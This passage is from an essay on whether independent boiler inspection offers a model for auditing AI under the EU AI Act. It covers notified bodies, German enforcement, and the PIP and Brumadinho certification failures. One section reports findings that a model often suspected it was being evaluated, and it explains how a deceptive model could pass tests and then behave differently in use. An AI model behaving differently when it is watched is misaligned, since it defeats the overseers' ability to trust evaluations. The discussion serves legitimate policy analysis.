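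Their analysis of this point describes the law before July 2026. The new Article 43(3) adds Annex VII's QMS audit and continuing surveillance to the product procedures. It also keeps the examination of the technical documentation and the notified body's right to run tests. This matters because under some product procedures the notified body mainly assesses the organisation.

Some product laws still let makers avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards, provided they also apply standards covering all the AI requirements. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product law already gives equivalent protection, so that it can limit duplicate AI Act duties, possibly including those on the quality management system (QMS). The Commission must also write AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, including the duty to have a QMS. The amendment does not expressly carry over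 the audit, so the gap that Jacobs and colleagues found could persist for machinery.

### General-purpose models

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, fall under separate rules that do not require a notified body to examine them. Their providers must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk", must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack. A voluntary code of practice calls in many cases for independent outside evaluators, who need not be notified bodies.

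The European Commission supervises the models through its AI Office. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate them, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The unit responsible for evaluations had only 36 staff shortly before these powers took effect (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*).

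The Commission may appoint outside experts to evaluate models on its behalf, but they must be independent of AI providers. A testing company that has AI providers as customers might find it hard to show that independence. The TÜV-Verband wants frontier models to undergo compulsory tests before sale, which would need a new law.

A notified body can still encounter such a model inside another system, such as a medical device that uses a language model. A CV-screening tool built on the same language model would need only internal control.

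The AI Office supervises many AI systems whose developer also built the underlying model. If one of these systems needs an outside assessment, as a biometric system may, the Commission must assign the assessment to a notified body, which then acts on the Commission's behalf. The provider pays the notified body directly, but the Commission can withdraw the task at any time if the body does poor work.

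### Standards, notified bodies and German authorities in December 2026

In December 2026 no provider needs an AI Act certificate, because the first high-risk rules are still a year away. Much of the system for issuing certificates is also unfinished. In July, harmonised standards for the high-risk requirements were still pending, and the European Union cited their delay as one reason for the new dates. A single published standard would probably not let the face-recognition company choose internal control, because the standards it applies have to cover all the requirements.

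Notified bodies are in short supply too. In May 2026, Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices, expected designation procedures under the AI Act to start in early 2027 at the earliest. That would leave less than two years to designate the notified bodies and assess the devices. The Commission lists designated bodies in a public database, NANDO, but it is unclear whether any country has yet designated one under the AI Act.

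The July amendment should make designation easier for companies such as the TÜV. A notified body for several kinds of product has to apply only once, and where the product law provides for it, a single procedure can cover both that law and the AI Act. New codes specify what each body may assess. A body that wants to check the boiler controller, for example, would need the code for pressure equipment and probably the one for machine learning that processes signals. Another code covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

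Notified bodies under existing product laws may also assess high-risk AI before they have a separate AI Act designation, if the authorities have already checked their independence and relevant expertise. They must apply for the designation by 28 January 2028. According to the regulation's preamble, this interim power lasts 18 months from July 2026, so it would end about six months before the product rules begin in August 2028. The article itself sets only the application deadline. Notified bodies whose applications are still pending when the rules begin could face legal uncertainty.

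Germany's implementing law, the KI-MIG, came into force on 29 July 2026. The Bundestag had adopted it on 11 June, and the Bundesrat, which represents the federal states, had agreed on 10 July (Simmons & Simmons, *The German AI Act Implementing Law*, 2026). The law makes the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for networks such as telecommunications and energy, the default market surveillance authority. The agency also receives complaints, coordinates the other authorities and is setting up a test environment, particularly for small companies (Bundesnetzagentur, 2026). Its main job is supervision, and it does not certify ordinary commercial systems before sale.

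The *Gesetz zur Durchführung der Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) divides supervision by field. The Bundesnetzagentur would deal with complaints about the CV-screening tool, and the financial regulator BaFin with the bank's credit score. The authorities that already supervise pressure equipment are also responsible for the boiler controller. The law creates an independent three-member chamber at the Bundesnetzagentur for biometric systems used by federal law enforcement. The states choose the authorities for their own public bodies, including state police forces.

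DAkkS's role under the KI-MIG is limited to assessing and monitoring the testing organisations that want to examine biometric AI. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) formally designates them until the government names a permanent authority. For AI in products, the existing authorities continue to assess, designate and monitor notified bodies. The TÜV-Verband welcomed the law in its July 2026 press release *KI-MIG* and asked the authorities to get market surveillance and designation working quickly.

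## Whether boiler inspection carries over to AI

The argument from precedent is that independent inspectors made steam boilers acceptably safe, so they can do the same for AI. It rests on five assumptions: people can see and count the failures, there is an agreed test with a known safety margin, the product changes slowly between inspections, inspectors stay honest when paid by those they inspect, and inspectors know the product as well as its maker does.

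All five conditions were roughly true of boilers, though some less than one might expect. For AI, critics have published objections on two of them, slow change and paid inspectors. The doubts about the other three, counting, safety margins and inspectors' knowledge, rest only on a comparison of boiler practice with AI testing.

### Counting the failures

When a boiler burst, people could argue about the cause but not about whether it had happened. Bias in a credit score can go unnoticed, because a woman who is wrongly refused credit sees only her own letter and does not know how the bank treated anyone else.

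Even an inspector needs many letters to detect a difference in error rates. The score in the earlier example led to wrongful refusals for 10 percent of reliable women and 4 percent of reliable men. Among 50 reliable women and 50 reliable men, that would be about five wrongful refusals for the women and two for the men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. An office that handles complaints one at a time would probably miss the pattern.

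But boiler failures were not very visible either. The defects that led to explosions were often inside the boiler, where hardly anyone looked before the associations' engineers climbed in. Inspection let them count these defects, and it could do the same for the faults in a credit score if inspectors had a right to see the inputs and decisions, as Wagner proposes for researchers. It would help less where nobody learns how the rejected applicants would have done.

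### A pressure test for software

To pass the pressure test, a boiler had to hold at well above its working pressure. Pressure is a single quantity, so walls that hold at 8 atmospheres will also hold at 3, at least until they corrode. One test therefore covered every pressure the owner was allowed to use.

A CV-screening tool has no equivalent of testing a boiler at double pressure, because its inputs do not lie on a scale from easy to hard. A tool that handles an unusual CV correctly may still get an ordinary one wrong. The tester has to rely on a sample, which is weak evidence about rare errors. If a system makes no serious error in *n* independent test cases, the tester can be 95 percent confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 3,000 cases without a serious error, the rate could still be about 1 in 1,000, or about 1,000 serious errors a year for a tool that handles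 a million applications annually. The calculation also assumes that the test cases resemble those the tool will process in use.

A boiler also cannot detect that it is being tested, whereas an AI model may suspect it. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that in 96 percent of cases in a UK government test, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an evaluation. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily cheat in it, but Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for dangerous behaviour, argues that such awareness undermines the evidence, because a model capable of deception may appear harmless under evaluation and act differently once in use.

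Machines that behave better under test have a precedent in Volkswagen's diesel cars, which the company programmed to recognise the official emissions test and clean their exhaust properly only then. European regulators later added measurements on the road. AI inspectors could likewise look at records from normal operation as well as test results.

Boiler inspectors worked for years before they had the Würzburg and Hamburg standards, which is a fair argument against waiting for perfect AI tests. But the engineers of the 1870s could at least use the water pressure test.

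Engineers can measure a safety margin for some AI systems. They can run the low-water controller on a factory boiler through thousands of simulated drops in water level and measure how many seconds before the danger point it shuts off the burner. For a general chatbot, it is hard to say even what unit to use for the margin.

### Systems that change after the inspection

Jacobs and colleagues call an examination of the product alone "inconclusive" for AI that keeps learning and for AI whose workings are opaque. A learning system can get worse after the test, for instance when its own decisions shape the data it learns from next and a small bias grows. With an opaque system, the assessor cannot infer from the cases tested how it will behave in others. The assessor therefore also has to audit the provider's quality management system, because much depends on how the provider detects and handles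 problems. Only repeated visits show whether staff follow the written procedures.

Under the internal control procedure in Annex VI of the EU AI Act, the provider must keep monitoring its system after sale, but Annex VI does not require regular outside audits like those in Annex VII.

The Austrian testing company TÜV AUSTRIA reached a similar conclusion after a security incident during tests of an unreleased OpenAI model. Its *Cybersecurity Incident During AI Evaluation Highlights the Importance of Independent AI Assurance* (2026) traces the incident to the model's interaction with its tools, permissions and technical infrastructure, and calls for continuous testing of the whole system. The company sells such testing, but an assessor who looks only at a model still cannot judge what the surrounding software allows it to do.

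None of this counts against the boiler precedent, because inspectors returned to each boiler at fixed intervals and paid attention to the stoker as well as the plates. Jacobs and colleagues ask for something similar, and this is probably the part of the precedent that applies best to AI. It is a reason not to let a provider earn a seal once and keep it without further inspection.

The old timetable carries over less well. Corrosion usually takes months or years to weaken a plate, while a provider can change its software in an afternoon. If a CV-screening tool runs on another company's language model, an update by that company can change the rankings even if the tool's own provider has changed nothing. A system can also get worse without being changed. For example, a credit score built on data from good years may be less accurate in a recession. AI inspectors would have to come when the software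 or its error rate changes, as well as at fixed intervals. Annex VII partly addresses this by requiring providers to report planned changes, but changes the provider did not plan are harder to catch.

### Inspectors paid by the inspected

Boiler owners paid their inspectors, and that arrangement seems to have worked. But owners had a selfish reason to want a strict inspector, even if many did not act on it. An owner whose boiler burst lost the boiler, often part of the factory, and weeks of production, though it was often workers who died. No single owner could dismiss the inspector, whereas an AI provider chooses its own notified body. And when a face-recognition system picks out the wrong visitor, the harm falls on someone who has no contract with the provider or the notified body.

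Jacobs and colleagues write that scholars have criticised the AI Act for leaving assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers they assess. Their sources on the Act's conformity assessments include Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius's *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) and Smuha and Yeung's *The European Union's AI Act* (2024).

In DW's *Germany's TÜV inspection system explained* (2019), Michael Adams, who researched the TÜV system as a professor in Hamburg, says that the early boiler inspection associations were non-profit and their engineers earned enough to work independently, whereas today's TÜV companies compete worldwide for lucrative contracts. (According to the article, the Prussian state paid the engineers, but in fact the associations paid them out of members' dues.) Adams asks "Where's the TÜV for the TÜV" and wants the state to check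 inspections at random and withdraw licences from those who do poor work. The article also covers two disasters that show how certification by a paid outsider can fail, though it does not discuss AI.

### The PIP breast implants

A subsidiary of TÜV Rheinland was the notified body for Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French maker of silicone breast implants. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, sets out the history in *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023). The subsidiary approved PIP's quality system on 22 October 1997 and renewed the approval in 2002, 2004 and 2007. On 15 March 2004, after breast implants had moved into the highest risk class, it also certified the design, which specified a Nusil-brand silicone gel. PIP had been filling implants with an unauthorised gel since October 2002.

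TÜV checked the breast implant maker PIP thirteen times between October 1997 and January 2010 without finding a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Prothèses mammaires PIP défectueuses*. Inspectors from the French health agency found the wrong gel during a two-day visit in March 2010. PIP had sold almost a million faulty implants, and an estimated 400,000 people were victims, most of them in Latin America. In France, more than half of the 30,000 women with PIP implants had them removed.

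The auditors could have found the fraud in PIP's purchase records. Orders for Nusil gel fell sharply from 2002. In 2004 PIP bought none, yet it made about 20,000 implants that were supposed to contain it. TÜV Rheinland argued in court that matching gel to implants would have meant sorting through orders for many raw materials and allowing for old stock, and that it had no reason to suspect anything. It said the implants' rupture rate from 2002 to 2007, around 0.04 percent, was similar to other makers'. The judges disagreed. The auditors admitted they had checked the purchasing department, and the court called the mismatch an obvious anomaly that justified an unannounced visit.

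A lower court held TÜV liable over faulty implants in 2013, but an appeals court overturned the ruling in July 2015, according to DW's *German TÜV 'not at fault' for faulty implants* (2015). In February 2017 the EU's Court of Justice decided that notified bodies had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or read a manufacturer's business records, but had to act on signs that a device might not meet the requirements. The Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021) announced that the appeals court had confirmed TÜV's liability in a second set of cases. The court accepted the claims of 13,456 women and rejected those of 6,205 others, whose documents did not show that they had the certified model.

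On 25 May 2023 the Cour de cassation upheld the finding that TÜV Rheinland had neglected its duties but overturned part of the 2021 judgment. The appeals court had blamed TÜV for the whole period from April 2001, although the fraud began in late 2002 and the appeals court itself had reasoned that the auditors should have noticed it in November 2004. The case went to the appeals court in Lyon, whose decisions the parties can appeal.

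TÜV Rheinland's *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) presents the company as a victim too, and the criminal courts did convict PIP's managers of defrauding TÜV Rheinland. The company also says its role was to verify the manufacturer's procedures, not to test the finished products.

None of these rulings found that TÜV Rheinland had ignored wrongdoing to keep its fee. Its auditors were not curious enough, which is a worrying precedent for AI because AI assessments consist largely of reading documents. PIP gave the auditors extensive files about a gel it was not using. An AI provider could similarly submit a description of one data set and train on another. Annex VII gives the notified body the means to catch this, but much depends on how often it uses them.

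### The Brumadinho dam

On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back mining waste collapsed at an iron ore mine owned by the Brazilian company Vale near Brumadinho. The mud killed 270 people, or 272 counting two unborn babies, as many reports do. *Dammbruch Brumadinho* (Schebitz, 2026) reports that a Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had checked the dam and certified its stability in September 2018.

The accusation is more serious than in the PIP case. ECCHR's *Criminal trial opens in Brazil against Vale and TÜV Süd employees* (2026), from a human rights organisation that supports the victims, says that the subsidiary certified the dam despite documented signs of serious structural risks. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse* describes the allegation that the certifiers switched to new, faulty calculation methods when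 they should have refused the certificate. TÜV SÜD denies any legal responsibility. In a statement quoted in Insurance Journal's *TÜV SÜD Hit by ‘Significant Damages’ Claim in Germany* (2021), it said it believed its Brazilian division and Vale had complied with local laws and standards.

Almost eight years after the Brumadinho dam collapse, the Munich court has yet to rule on TÜV SÜD's liability. About 1,500 people are suing the company there for roughly €600 million. The court is applying Brazilian law, and the claimants argue that without a certificate there would have been evacuations and public warnings, according to a statement by their lawyers (Pogust Goodhead, *Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). The court resumed hearing witnesses on 2 December 2026. It still has to decide whether the German parent company is responsible for events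 in Brazil, and the technical reports it ordered had not arrived by late November (KNA, *Schadenersatzprozess gegen TÜV-Süd wegen Staudammbruch geht weiter*, 2026).

In Brazil, the criminal trial of 16 employees of Vale and TÜV SÜD began in February 2026. Munich prosecutors have been investigating a German TÜV SÜD manager since 2019 on suspicion of negligent homicide, but have not brought charges. ECCHR's *Brumadinho-Dammbruch* warns that the time limit for prosecution runs out in January 2029.

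If the still unproven allegation is true, Brumadinho is the case that critics of paid certifiers fear most, in which a client needs a certificate to keep working and the certifier finds a way to issue it.

### Accreditation and liability

Two disasters cannot show how often paid certifiers fail, because sound certificates are rarely written about. Despite the criticism, Adams thinks that without the work of TÜV inspectors "we could all be dead".

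Defenders of the system can point to accreditation. For assessments under Annex VII, the European accreditation organisation recommends EN ISO/IEC 17065, the standard for bodies that certify products. Jacobs and colleagues find the requirements for assessors well suited to AI, though they work for the German accreditation body and are in a sense judging their own trade. Accreditation can also fail in the way certification failed at PIP. An accreditor who mainly reads a certifier's procedures may miss a careless audit, as TÜV Rheinland's auditors missed the gel. The EU strengthened notified bodies' powers to inspect makers of medical devices in 2017, but Prescrire, a French medical journal, expected the change to take years to have any effect.

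Liability gives a certifier a financial reason to be careful. In February 2023 the appeals court in Aix-en-Provence ordered TÜV Rheinland to pay 13 PIP victims an average of €16,555 each, according to Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023). If all 13,456 women admitted in 2021 received that much, the total would be over €220 million. But liability works slowly, and DW notes that negligence is hard to prove and that TÜV SÜD's terms refer to liability for intent or gross negligence.

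Lawsuits would probably work even less well for AI. A woman with a ruptured implant knows she has been harmed and can find out who made the implant, but a rejected job applicant may not know that a program ranked her. Her loss may also be too small to justify a lawyer's fee.

So inspection can work even when the inspected pay for it, but boiler owners were in a different position from AI providers in two ways. They stood to lose a lot themselves if the inspector was careless, and they could hire and dismiss the inspector only as a group. Lawmakers could imitate the second condition by letting an authority assign the assessor, as the AI Act already does for some of the systems that the AI Office supervises.

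### Knowing the machine as well as its maker

Isambert, the Mannheim society's first inspector, could climb into a boiler and see most of what mattered for its safety. He may not have known more about building boilers than the firms that made them, but he saw how boilers from many makers failed in use.

A notified body that assesses a small company's face-recognition system could be in much the same position. The developer of a frontier model, however, has a large advantage over an outside tester. It has the training data, the model's parameters and earlier versions, while the tester may only have access to the finished model through an interface. The developer also has far more specialists than the AI Office's small evaluation unit.

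Computing power is a further obstacle. Inspectors needed water and a pump to pressure-test a boiler, whereas letting a model work for hours on each of several hundred tasks is expensive. Hardly any outsider could repeat the training to check the developer's account of it.

Sometimes even the provider of an AI system lacks information an inspector would need. A company that builds a CV-screening tool on someone else's language model cannot hand over the model's training data if it has never seen it. A boiler owner had not built the boiler either, but the inspector could examine the whole boiler at the factory.

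One answer is a public tester with its own experts. The UK's AI Security Institute tests leading systems before and after release and works with government security experts, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. As a state body, it also avoids the problem of being paid by the companies it tests. But the factsheet describes "close collaboration with developers", which is a weaker basis for access than a boiler inspector's right of entry. The institute's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?* draws on interviews with 25 experts about how auditing models, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents could become harder as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy.

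Outside testers do not need to match a developer in everything. Like the boiler engineers, they could learn from seeing many systems fail, including failures that rival developers would never show each other. To do this they would have to share their findings, which is difficult for certifiers who compete for clients and owe them secrecy. Prescrire printed a complaint that GMED, a French notified body for medical devices, had blocked a request for information by citing its contract with the manufacturer. The boiler inspection associations mostly served separate regions and had less to hide from each other, which probably made it easier for them to agree on common standards.
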